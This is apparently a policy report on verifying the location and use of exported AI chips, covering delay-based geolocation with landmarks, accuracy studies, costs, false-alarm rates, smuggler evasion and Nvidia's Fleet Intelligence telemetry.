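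A landmark might be faulty, or an attacker might control it. Sheng and colleagues therefore assume that a chosen share of landmarks is dishonest, and in each direction they ignore that share of the tightest limits. This makes the region larger, but a few false circles can no longer exclude the chip's true location. The same step would also compensate for some of the errors that a 95 percent curve allows even when landmarks are honest.

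Adding landmarks usually shrinks the region. In the Johor example, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would rule out part of the Singapore circle. But no set of landmarks could reliably distinguish Johor from Singapore, because 20 kilometres of extra fibre adds only 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip.

The later proposal would repeat the whole check over hours or days before flagging a chip. It would also compare suspicious readings with other evidence, such as the route the messages took.

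### How accurate the measurements have been

Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with a hypothetical smuggling case between Japan and China, using average ping times from a public website and assuming that the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A server in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds to Osaka, which at fibre speed puts it within 933 kilometres of the landmark. That area doesn't include any of China, so a chip there would pass. A server in Shanghai has a one-way delay of 24.24 milliseconds, which puts it within 4,848 kilometres. That area includes parts of China, so the chip would face an investigation.

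This result holds only if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo circle would grow to about 1,400 kilometres and include Shanghai, which is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka. The chip that really is in Tokyo would then fail a strict check. A landmark in Tokyo would solve this, because the chip could easily reply within 1 or 2 milliseconds, which would clear it at either speed. This is a good reason to put landmarks in the cities where the chips are.

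Accuracy studies with larger samples have used ordinary internet servers. Kohls and Diaz (2022) designed VerLoc to check the locations of servers in decentralised networks. According to the later proposal, VerLoc had a median error below 100 kilometres in Europe, using 80 landmarks sampled from a network of 3,500 nodes. Europe's dense networks suit this kind of measurement.

Sheng and colleagues tested their method in the United States. They placed 37 landmarks in commercial cloud data centres, 34 of them in the US, two in Canada and one in Mexico. Their targets were 450 devices belonging to RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with registered locations. These devices could not run the team's software, so the landmarks timed ordinary pings instead of signed replies. The team also ran a version with 450 RIPE Atlas devices as landmarks.

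| Landmarks | Targets with uncertainty under 100 km | Targets with uncertainty under 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% |

The later proposal overstates the precision of the 450-landmark result by describing it as similar to VerLoc's figure of 100 kilometres. More than half of the targets had an uncertainty above 100 kilometres. Sheng and colleagues' uncertainty is also a more demanding measure than VerLoc's error, because it is the furthest a target could be from its claimed position, while error is the distance between the estimated and true positions.

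The 1,000-kilometre column may be more useful for export controls. That distance is enough to tell Singapore from China, but not always Japan or Vietnam from China. Increasing the number of landmarks from 37 to 450 raised the share of targets under that limit by only ten percentage points. Sheng and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to targets' poor connections to neighbouring networks, which extra landmarks can't fix.

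Much of the accuracy in the study came from calibration. With 450 landmarks, the calibrated curve gave an uncertainty under 1,000 kilometres for 95 percent of targets, compared with about 85 percent for an older method that fits a straight line to the calibration data and 67 percent for the plain fibre bound. The vacuum bound would do worse still. A monitor that relied on it, so that its results would hold against any conceivable equipment, would therefore be unable to clear many compliant chips unless it had landmarks very close to them.

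### Tests on AI chips

Alpay and Alpay ran some of the few published location measurements on rented AI chips. In their first attempt, they measured the delay between a rented machine in Sofia and 30 fixed points around the world. Each delay placed the machine within a circle around that point, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. They checked the claimed site and ten false ones against this result, and the check wrongly accepted Reykjavik, nearly 4,000 kilometres from Sofia. Timing alone could not distinguish the two cities, so they turned to network records.

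They did much better by having RIPE Atlas devices send messages towards the machine. For a server with a B200, 169 devices responded. They discarded one because its reply was too fast for its registered location to be correct. Measurements from the other 168 put the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which alone showed that the server was within 79 kilometres of that device. The result for an older V100 was 270 kilometres, as the nearest reliable device was much further away. In both cases, the method rejected all 11 false locations they tried.

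These figures are encouraging, but in both tests the host server's network software sent the timed reply without any signature from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay store the timing results and a fingerprint of the GPU in one certificate and argue that this ties the location to the chip. But storing two measurements together doesn't prove that one machine produced both. A server in the right city could answer the timed messages while a GPU elsewhere supplied the fingerprint.

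Supporters of location checks also point to a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. Transformer describes it as successful and says it used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service for running software in Google's data centres. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from a group campaigning for the bill, likewise mentions working prototypes on H100s and claims a precision of about 50 miles (80 kilometres). Neither source says who ran the demonstration, how many chips and landmarks it involved or how large the errors were. The demonstration is some evidence that the software can work on an H100, but not that it can locate chips to within 50 miles across the countries where smuggling happens.

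Nvidia has built its own version, which it had shown privately but not yet released when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. Customers would install the software, which would time messages between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. According to Reuters, it is about as accurate as other internet-based location services, but that is hard to judge without figures.

The most useful missing test would time signed replies from many GPUs in places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Johor, Bangkok and Hanoi, and compare the results with the GPUs' known locations. It would show how long the signing takes and how good the connections are in those places.

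### What a basic system would cost

Brass and Aarne estimate that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They assume that a few dozen landmarks are enough, because the system would only have to show that chips are outside restricted countries. They also assume that ordinary servers are adequate and that existing chips need only new software or firmware.

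Their figures for each server, which they call extremely tentative, are $1,500 to $3,000 for setup and $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance. Fifty landmarks would then cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years, so the estimate is plausible except at the top of the range. These figures exclude the chipmaker's firmware work and the staff time needed to follow up each failed check.

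A later IAPS estimate, quoted by Transformer, is much higher, at 100 to 500 servers costing about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimates may differ partly because locating chips accurately anywhere in the world takes more landmarks than showing that they are not in China. AI Frontiers gives a similar upper figure of just under 500 landmarks for good accuracy worldwide, and suggests that a system focused on the countries with the most smuggling could be smaller.

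Even the top of the later range, $12.5 million, is small next to the value of the chips. It would buy 250 H100s at the $50,000 each in the broker's order mentioned earlier. But it is nearly a quarter of the $55 million that CNAS cited as BIS's enforcement budget, so it matters whether the government or the chipmakers would pay for the landmarks.

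## False alarms, silent chips and evasion

A fast signed reply can clear a chip of suspicion, but a slow or missing one has several possible explanations. The chip may be in China, in the right data centre behind a slow connection, or switched off for repair, or its holder may be tampering with the measurement. A monitor that can't tell these cases apart will waste its investigators' time and annoy companies that have done nothing wrong.

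### Why honest chips fail the check

Congestion is the easiest cause to deal with, because it passes and the monitor keeps only the fastest reply.

Indirect routes can last for months. Some large cloud companies also run private backbones, which carry traffic between their own sites before it enters the public internet. If the entry point is hundreds of kilometres from the chip, every message takes that detour. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a later proposal, requires operators to change their firewall rules. If an operator hasn't done this, the chip may not reply at all.

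Near a border, as in Gdansk, even a fast reply may not show which side a chip is on. Seoul, about 40 kilometres from North Korea, is harder still. Brass and Aarne have a similar problem in their earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips*, where the circle for the chip in Tokyo leaves North Korea as a theoretical possibility. They dismiss it because North Korea's internet connections are so poor that a chip there would be very unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds. This is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of local networks, which the strict bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

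A monitor could also stop using hard limits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method that uses each landmark's past measurements to estimate how likely the chip is to be in each place, then picks the most likely one. This should handle regular detours in internet traffic better. But it assumes that the chip's connection resembles those measured in the past, and a smuggler has a strong incentive to make it different.

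### 1,000 diverted chips among 100,000

Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 chips, of which 1 percent have been diverted to China. The check flags 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. These figures are invented for illustration.

| | Chips | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Honest | 99,000 | 990 | 98,010 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,890 | 98,110 |

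Of the flags, 52 percent are wrong, even though the check is right about 99 percent of honest chips. There are 99 honest chips for every diverted one, so a small error rate among honest chips produces slightly more flags than a high success rate among diverted ones. The share of chips that are diverted, here 1 percent, is called the base rate. Wrongly flagged chips are usually called false positives, but Brass and Aarne call them false negatives because they count clearance as the positive result.

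The flags are still useful, because a flagged chip has a 48 percent chance of being in China, compared with 1 percent for a chip picked at random. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location verification would let BIS focus its limited resources. In this example, BIS could ignore 98 percent of the chips and still find 90 percent of the diverted ones. But a flag alone would be a poor reason to fine a company or switch off its machines.

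The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the share of chips that have been diverted. If only 0.1 percent of the chips had been diverted, 92 percent of the flags would be wrong. If 5 percent had been diverted, only 17 percent of the flags would be wrong, which is a good argument for starting with the countries and kinds of buyer where diversion is most common.

In October 2026 Nvidia called the known diversion of controlled products negligible compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This implies a low base rate of diversion, which would make most flags false alarms. Nvidia's claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate or with Huang's later admission to the Senate. But neither the estimate nor the admission gives the base rate among the chips in a particular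 registry, since the most heavily smuggled batches may never have been registered.

The assumed error rate could also be far too low. Brass and Aarne's experiments suggested that the strict bound might fail to clear more than half of honest chips. In that case the monitor would flag at least 49,500 honest chips alongside the 900 diverted ones, and 98 percent of its flags would be wrong. Whether the rate is closer to 1 percent or 50 percent depends mostly on how near the landmarks are to the data centres and how well they are connected to them.

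### What repeated checks gain

Repeating the check could reduce these errors. Suppose the monitor checks every chip three times and flags it only if it fails at least twice. If the errors were independent, the number of wrongly flagged chips would drop from 990 to about 30. The number of diverted chips caught would rise from 900 to 972, because a diverted chip that passed one check by luck would probably fail the other two. About 3 percent of flags would be wrong.

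Real failures are not independent, though, because GPUs in the same server share its connection, and servers in the same building usually share a firewall and an internet provider. Suppose 792 of the 990 false alarms come from a few sites with permanently indirect routes, and the other 198 from temporary congestion. Three checks would remove nearly all of the 198 but none of the 792. About 45 percent of flags would still be wrong, hardly better than with a single check. Repeated checks would also fail to catch the 100 diverted chips that the first check missed if their holder has found a reliable way to beat the test.

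The later proposal's plan to wait for a consistent pattern over hours or days filters out congestion but not indirect routes, because they also produce a consistent pattern. The proposal's other suggestions are more useful here: tracing the path that messages take, comparing it with records of how networks connect, and asking the internet provider about unusual routes.

One advantage of shared failures is that an investigator can resolve them together. The 792 chips might be at only three or four sites, and a single conversation with the network engineers at each site, or a landmark rented nearby, could clear hundreds of chips. BIS should therefore probably count its workload in sites rather than chips.

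### When a chip stops reporting

If a chip sends no reply, its distance can't be estimated. The chip may be switched off for maintenance, broken, in a warehouse waiting for its next owner, or in a data centre that deliberately has no outside connection. It may also be in Shenzhen, with a new owner who has blocked the landmarks.

Silence is stronger evidence of diversion when reporting is required, because fewer honest chips are silent. Suppose that all 1,000 diverted chips among the same 100,000 have stopped reporting. If reporting is voluntary and 60 percent of honest holders don't report, 59,400 honest chips are silent, and a silent chip has a 1.7 percent chance of being diverted. That is only slightly more than the 1 percent chance for any chip. If reporting is required and only 0.5 percent of honest chips miss a report without an explanation, 495 honest chips are silent, and a silent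 chip has a 67 percent chance of being diverted.

The monitor also needs to know when to expect each report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that a timing check works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. Any servers in the Supermicro case that never reached the declared buyer's data centre would never have sent a first report, and without a due date, nobody would have noticed that the report was missing.

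A useful record for each chip would include the shipping date, the deadline for the first report, the interval between later reports and any planned downtime. It would also have to be updated when the chip changes owner. The notifications that CNAS (2025) proposed would help with this. The later proposal would have owners report resale and decommissioning.

No general legal duty of this kind existed in early December 2026, when the Chip Security Act was still a bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia had just announced a narrower requirement, under which some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI will have to use Fleet Intelligence. Silence could begin to be informative when it comes from those companies,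 but it still means very little from anyone else.

### Checking the holder's explanation

When a chip stops reporting, investigators can start by checking other chips in the same server, building or shipment. If one GPU in a server stops reporting and the rest continue, a hardware fault is likely. If a whole building stops at once, the cause may be a power cut or a new firewall rule, and the chips should resume reporting within days. It is much more worrying if five hundred chips from one shipment never send a first report.

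The next step is to check the holder's explanation, which should be backed by records or other evidence. A chip sent for repair goes back to the supplier, a buyer can confirm a sale, and someone can visit the warehouse where a chip is said to be stored.

Failure rates give a rough test of claims that chips have broken. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. A company with 1,000 chips that reports 50 dead ones in a year is claiming roughly ten times that rate. This should prompt questions but wouldn't prove anything, since the study's rate represents only about five chips a year, and GPUs in a hotter or busier data centre could well fail more often. The investigator could ask to see the dead chips, or a receipt if the company has scrapped them. A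 company that had sold the chips to China would have to find 50 convincing substitutes to show the investigator.

If the explanation doesn't hold up, an investigator can request a live video tour, demand particular chips from the holder at short notice, or visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using timing first to detect anomalies, and keeping the more intrusive checks for following them up.

A chip that starts responding again after a silence is also worth checking. Brass and Aarne suggest recording how long each chip usually takes to reply, because a sudden change could mean that it has moved. Switching internet providers could also change the reply time, so this too is only a reason to ask questions.

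### What a dishonest holder can and can't fake

Timing works well against simple tricks. Declaring a false location does not change the distance bound, and using a proxy (a server elsewhere that passes messages on) or deliberately delaying the reply only widens the circle of possible locations. AI Frontiers notes that a heavily delayed reply might be consistent with a chip anywhere on Earth, which is itself suspicious.

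Added delay is more dangerous if the monitor tries to estimate exactly where a chip is. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which attackers used delay to shift an estimated location by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. Delay is less of a threat if the monitor only checks whether it can rule out China, because extra delay is never evidence that a chip is outside China.

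| Evasion | Effect on the timing check | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| False declared location | None | Almost nothing |
| Proxy or added delay | Chip is harder to clear | A cheap server |
| Unusually fast link | Can beat a limit based on ordinary connections | A leased line, or access to a state's network |
| Compromised device key | A decoy passes as the chip | Specialist laboratory work on each chip |
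| Compromised landmarks | False timings | Breaking into several protected servers |

A fast link can defeat a calibrated limit, so its price matters. Brass and Aarne estimate, very roughly, that renting a dedicated fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. That would be expensive for a company with a few servers, but one line can carry the replies of every chip at a site, so the cost per chip falls as the number of chips rises. With 2,400 chips, the top estimate comes to about $49 per chip a month.

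No link can beat the strict bound, so fast links are mainly a problem near borders and wherever the monitor has relaxed its limits to avoid flagging compliant chips. Relaxing the limits reduces false alarms but makes smuggling harder to detect, because a smuggler with a good connection can use each extra millisecond allowed for poor ones.

A compromised key is worse, because a decoy in the right city can then use it to reply within even the strictest time limit. But the cost of extracting keys, unlike that of a fast link, grows with the number of chips.

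Attackers can also target the landmarks. In a study by Jiang and colleagues that Brass and Aarne cite, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. Sheng and colleagues' method of discarding the tightest limits offers some protection as long as most landmarks are uncompromised. Brass and Aarne also warn against putting many landmarks inside a restricted country, where the state could physically access them.

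### Small traders and state-backed buyers

Brass and Aarne sort adversaries by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. An ordinary American technology company would spend little on cheating and would lose a lot if caught. A shell company or an intelligence service might spend heavily, but the shell company needs to stay hidden, while the intelligence service may not care who finds out.

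Smuggling cases vary just as widely in size. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, or about five H100s at the $50,000 price in the broker's order mentioned earlier. In a much larger case, US authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026 whom they accuse of sending China more than $300 million of GPU servers with papers made out for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

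Someone moving five chips is unlikely to rent a private fibre line or hire a laboratory. It is cheaper to keep the chips from contacting the landmarks, so a small trader's chips will usually be detected only by their failure to respond, if at all. A network with $300 million at stake can afford much more, and a buyer with state backing might already have the fibre and the laboratory.

Such a buyer may also not care about being detected. The Chip Security Act would let the US government learn where a diverted chip was but not disable it, as Infobae notes, and flagging a chip that is already running in China won't bring it back. Detection might still worry the intermediaries in Malaysia, Singapore or the United States, because prosecutors can charge them and suppliers can cut them off.

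### Does an imperfect check still deter?

Supporters of location verification admit that someone could evade it. Brass and Aarne compare it to a spam filter, which stops most junk mail, but a careful sender can get past it. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive.

This is plausible, but it depends on the numbers. Consider a smuggler who stands to gain $1 million from a deal and to lose $4 million in fines, prison time and future business if the authorities catch him. He breaks even when the chance of getting caught is 20 percent. A monitoring system that raises the chance from 5 to 10 percent won't change his mind, but one that raises it from 10 to 25 percent makes the deal unprofitable on average. If getting caught would cost him only $1 million, he will carry on until the chance reaches 50 percent. Short prison sentences, like the year and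 a day that a California court gave one smuggler, therefore make any monitoring system less of a deterrent.

BIS also needs enough resources to investigate the chips that are flagged. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would leave it short. If BIS can investigate only 200 of the 1,890 flagged chips in the example, most of the smugglers will hear nothing from the agency and will learn that flags often go uninvestigated.

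Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that legitimate firms would spend money on unproven systems and on reporting false positives, while existing smuggling networks would keep hiding the real buyers behind third countries and complex financing. It calls the likely result "regulatory theater". In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

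Smugglers do adapt. The alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case were an elaborate response to inspections. But the alleged scheme also required warehouses, thousands of replicas and helpers who could later testify. If a timing check forced smugglers to keep chips offline, run decoys or rent private lines, each of these would add expense and give investigators something else to find. The critics have a stronger argument about the burden of false alarms on honest operators. An honest operator in Johor with a badly routed connection could face repeated inquiries, and the example above suggests that there may be as many chips in this position as smuggled ones.

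No location scheme has been running long enough to show how smugglers respond. Such a scheme would most likely affect commercial middlemen who handle many new chips and want to stay in business. It would probably do less to stop someone carrying a few servers across a border, and least to stop a government determined to get the chips.

### Chips already sold

A check can only flag chips that take part in it, and most of the chips already in China probably never will. Nvidia designed its location feature as an optional update, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Even if Nvidia extended it to older chips, the owner of a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen would have no reason to install it.

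Making the update compulsory would only partly help. An owner in China could ignore the order, and older chips may not be secure enough for a reliable check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 appears to have rollback protection, which stops a holder from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws, but that the current version is probably too weak. A secure system might therefore need new chips.

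Lawful owners could still enrol the chips they have. Each chip that reported from Malaysia or Thailand would come off the list of possibly missing chips, and BIS could then ask about the rest. This would work best where sellers kept good records of serial numbers and buyers, and worst for chips that passed through several resellers or a company that no longer exists.

A location system introduced now could slow the growth of China's stock of smuggled chips, but would do almost nothing about the large number already there. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, equates the chips thought to have been smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Those chips will matter less as they wear out and newer models outpace them.

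## Reporting how chips are used: telemetry and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Even a perfect location check would not show BIS whether a GPU in Johor was training a model, answering customers' questions or idle. To learn that, a monitor needs telemetry, the automatic reports a machine sends about its state. Data-centre operators already collect telemetry because an overheating GPU or a faulty cable can stop an expensive job. Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence for this routine monitoring and now also promotes it as a defence against smuggling.

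### From the server to the dashboard

Fleet Intelligence consists of an agent, which here means a monitoring program on each server and not an AI agent, and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Data moves through it as follows:

1. The operator installs the agent and enrols the server with a token from Nvidia. The agent first checks that the server has a supported GPU and recent enough software.
2. Once a minute, the agent reads the state of the machine. According to Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026), it covers each GPU's power, temperature, clock speed, utilization, memory and error codes, as well as the server's processor, disks, network and drivers.
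3. The agent sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud, also once a minute by default, and adds an inventory of the hardware every hour.
4. Once a day, the agent collects attestation evidence from each GPU that supports it, and Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or fail.
5. The operator sees the results on a web dashboard. Nvidia's *Inventory* guide describes a panel for each server with its hardware details, status, graphs and current alerts.

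The agent should use less than 1 percent of the server's processor time and less than 500 megabytes of memory, according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide.

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, while it was still in development. Early users of the service, then called GPU Health, included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026, free of charge. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that some foreign neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) would have to use it. That is a small share of what Nvidia has sold, given that ChinaTalk puts the capacity available to Chinese firms alone at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the 100,000 figure measures how widely operators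 have adopted the tool, not how well it catches diversion.

At general release, the service supported Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Version 1.4 added Ampere and Ada Lovelace, two older generations that it had rejected, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. An operator can now enrol A100s, the model in the Janford Realtor case. Attestation still works only on Blackwell and later GPUs, so for an A100 or H100 the service must rely on the serial number that the host server reports, and a dishonest holder can make the host report any number.

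### What the operator can switch off

The service is optional for most customers, which may limit its use against smugglers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted when Nvidia announced it. Operators who enrol can still turn off the measurements, the hardware inventory and the attestation separately, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* guide. They can also send readings as rarely as once a day, leave out chosen components, or write everything to local files instead of sending it to Nvidia.

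These settings are sensible in a maintenance tool, but a rule that required operators to "use Fleet Intelligence" would leave a large gap unless it also specified which reports each server must send and how often. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce its requirement for neoclouds or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

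Some features would help an auditor notice gaps. Since version 1.8, the dashboard has charted the share of machines online over the previous ten days. If an operator removes a server, it stays in the inventory report with its original enrolment date and the time of removal. If 200 servers were removed on the same afternoon, an auditor could see this and ask why.

Nvidia describes the agent as read-only and publishes its source code. Operators can inspect the code, or save a sample of the output, to check that the agent collects only machine data and not their customers' work. That should ease worries about customer data, but some operators may still not want Nvidia to know how busy their GPUs are, because it competes with them through its own cloud business, DGX Cloud.

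The agent is "read-only" in that it doesn't change the machine, but the holder could still falsify the readings. In Nvidia's description, the GPU signs the attestation evidence, but the agent collects the power and utilization figures through ordinary software on the host. A holder could write a modified agent that reported 5 percent utilization while the GPUs ran at full speed. The daily attestation would probably still pass, because it checks the GPU's firmware and configuration, not the host software that reports the readings.

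An honest operator has no reason to falsify readings, and doing so would spoil its own maintenance data. The telemetry is therefore much weaker evidence about operators who have something to hide.

### How Fleet Intelligence determines location

Nvidia says neoclouds will use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Its public documents explain the identity check in detail but leave the source of the location data unclear. It could come from the operator's own declaration, the server's network address or measured delay.

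The documents give the most detail on declared location. The operator groups servers into compute zones, each representing a region or data centre, and enters the zone's name when enrolling the agent. According to Nvidia's *Grouping and Tagging*, the agent passes this name to the service, where users can edit the zone's GPS coordinates. Nvidia's *Update compute zone* describes a command that lets a customer's administrator set the zone's city, country, latitude and longitude. The coordinates are entered by users rather than measured by a satellite receiver.

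The service also records a public network address for each server. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* lists fields for this address and for a location, but doesn't explain whether the location comes from the zone, the address or something else. It lists no field for round-trip time.

It is unclear whether Fleet Intelligence uses communications latency to locate chips, because the timing software that Reuters reported on in December 2025 may not be part of the service. TRT World attributes the description of that software to an Nvidia official, and quotes a company statement about software for monitoring the "health and inventory" of a GPU fleet. Much of the press therefore treated the location feature and the fleet service as one product. Nvidia's announcement that month and its general-release post described only zones. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers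 to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the service uses latency, but this may only repeat the earlier reports.

The release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 don't list a delay-based location check either. Version 1.5 added measurements of the delay between the agent and Nvidia's service, but their stated purpose is troubleshooting. Nvidia might still time messages on its own servers without telling customers, or offer the location check separately. Timing the daily attestation wouldn't give a useful distance, because a full attestation takes far too long.

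The documents therefore don't settle the question. This matters because the two documented kinds of evidence are easy to fake. If a holder moved 100 servers from Johor to Shenzhen, it could keep the old zone name and use the agent's standard proxy setting to send traffic through Johor. The inventory would then show a Malaysian zone, Malaysian coordinates and probably a Malaysian network address, and genuine Blackwell GPUs would still pass attestation every day. Only a timed reply, or some check that Nvidia has not described, would reveal the move.

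Nvidia's *Get inventory report* explains that the company can also sign the inventory report, which includes serial numbers, network addresses, attestation results and locations. The signature would stop an operator from editing the report before giving it to BIS, but the location could still be false, because Nvidia would be signing whatever the operator had entered. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not said how it will check locations during audits. Until it does, BIS should treat the location in these reports as the operator's claim.

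### What a regulator might want to know about use

"Use" can mean several things, and telemetry is much better at measuring some of them than others.

| What the regulator wants to know | Evidence it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours: how many chips ran, and for how long | Inventory and regular activity readings | The holder may falsify or withhold readings |
| Total computation: how many arithmetic operations the chips did | Counts of operations, or an estimate from speed and time | Chips rarely run near their peak speed |
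| Whether the chips were training a model or running one | Patterns in power, chip activity and network traffic | The patterns overlap, and the holder can change them |
| The content of the work, and for whom | Code, data, models and customer records | Ordinary telemetry contains none of these |

Chip-hours are the simplest measure. If 10,000 GPUs are busy for 90 days, they run for 21.6 million chip-hours. The total can show that a large cluster is in use, or that a buyer who claimed to need 10,000 GPUs has left most of them switched off, but not how much computation the GPUs did.

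In Nvidia's monitoring tools, GPU utilization normally means the share of time during which the GPU was running any program, so a GPU that spends most of each second waiting for data from memory can show 100 percent. The share of peak arithmetic speed that the GPU reaches is more useful for measuring total computation, and it is usually much lower. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent when it trained the largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) on up to 16,000 H100s.

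Nvidia's software also has a profiling component, which can better measure how hard parts of the GPU are working. The agent includes this component by default, but operators can switch it off, and the configuration guide uses it as the example of how to do so.

### Estimating total computation

Without a direct count, a monitor can estimate total computation as

*C* = *N* × *P* × *U* × *t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *P* is the peak speed of each, *U* is the share of peak speed reached and *t* is the running time in seconds.

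Suppose a company with 10,000 H100s appears to have trained a model for about three months. An H100's peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The monitor doesn't know exactly how many GPUs worked on the model, how efficiently they ran or how much time they lost to faults and restarts, so it makes three estimates. The ranges are invented, but the efficiency is in line with Meta's.

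| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs on the run | 8,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of peak speed | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Days of training | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Total operations | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The high estimate is 2.3 times the low one. Most of the spread comes from the share of peak speed, which is also the hardest of the three inputs to observe from outside. The real error is probably smaller, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges. But the peak speed is also uncertain, and if the company trained with 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is twice as high, the high estimate would double to 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

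A monitor who used the dashboard's utilization figure in the formula would get a less accurate result. If the dashboard showed 95 percent but the GPUs reached only 40 percent of peak speed, the result would be 2.4 times too high.

Even a rough estimate can be useful, because legal thresholds tend to be far apart. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's law on frontier models applies above 10<sup>26</sup>. Every estimate above falls between these two thresholds, including the one for 8-bit training.

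However, the estimate assumes that all the GPUs were working on one model. If the company trained ten smaller models, the total would be the same, but the middle estimate for each would be 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the EU threshold. A company could also split one large run between data centres, or among accounts at different cloud companies, so that no single operator saw the whole run. It is therefore probably easier to establish how many operations the GPUs performed than which model the operations were used for.

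Electricity use offers a rough check on the inputs. The standard server version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them can draw up to 7 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. Idle GPUs draw far less. A holder can falsify the power readings that its own agent sends much more easily than those from the electricity company's meter. A site that reported idle GPUs but used several megawatts more than expected for an idle site would need to explain the difference. Power use can't replace a count of operations, though, because GPUs also use a lot of power to move data.

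### Metering on the chip

With on-chip metering, a chip could instead count its own operations. A counter would go up each time the chip did a certain amount of arithmetic. At regular intervals, the firmware would sign the count, along with the time and a fresh random number, and the host would pass the signed data to the monitor. The monitor would subtract each chip's previous count from its new one and add up the differences.

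This would remove two weaknesses of ordinary telemetry. The host could not alter a signed count without invalidating the signature, and nobody would have to guess what share of its peak speed the chip had reached. A holder could still refuse to forward the counts, but if nobody could reset the counter, the count after the chip reconnected would include any work the chip had done in the meantime.

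The design requires genuine firmware (which attestation can check), a device key that stays inside the chip, and a counter that keeps its value through a restart. The designers also have to choose what to count, since 16-bit and 8-bit multiplications are different amounts of work. If the count left out a number format, developers would have a reason to use that format.

An accurate meter still couldn't show what the operations were for, because a weather simulation and a language model both consist largely of arithmetic on big tables of numbers. The meter also wouldn't connect a chip's work to a particular model, so it wouldn't reveal when ten small runs add up to one large one.

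### Checking the records of a training run

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to make that connection in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early and influential plan for verifying limits on AI training. ("Chinchilla" was a DeepMind language model.) A model is a huge set of numbers called weights, which change throughout training. In Shavit's scheme, chips would occasionally record a short digest of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep records of the whole training run, including the data, settings and copies of the weights from different stages.

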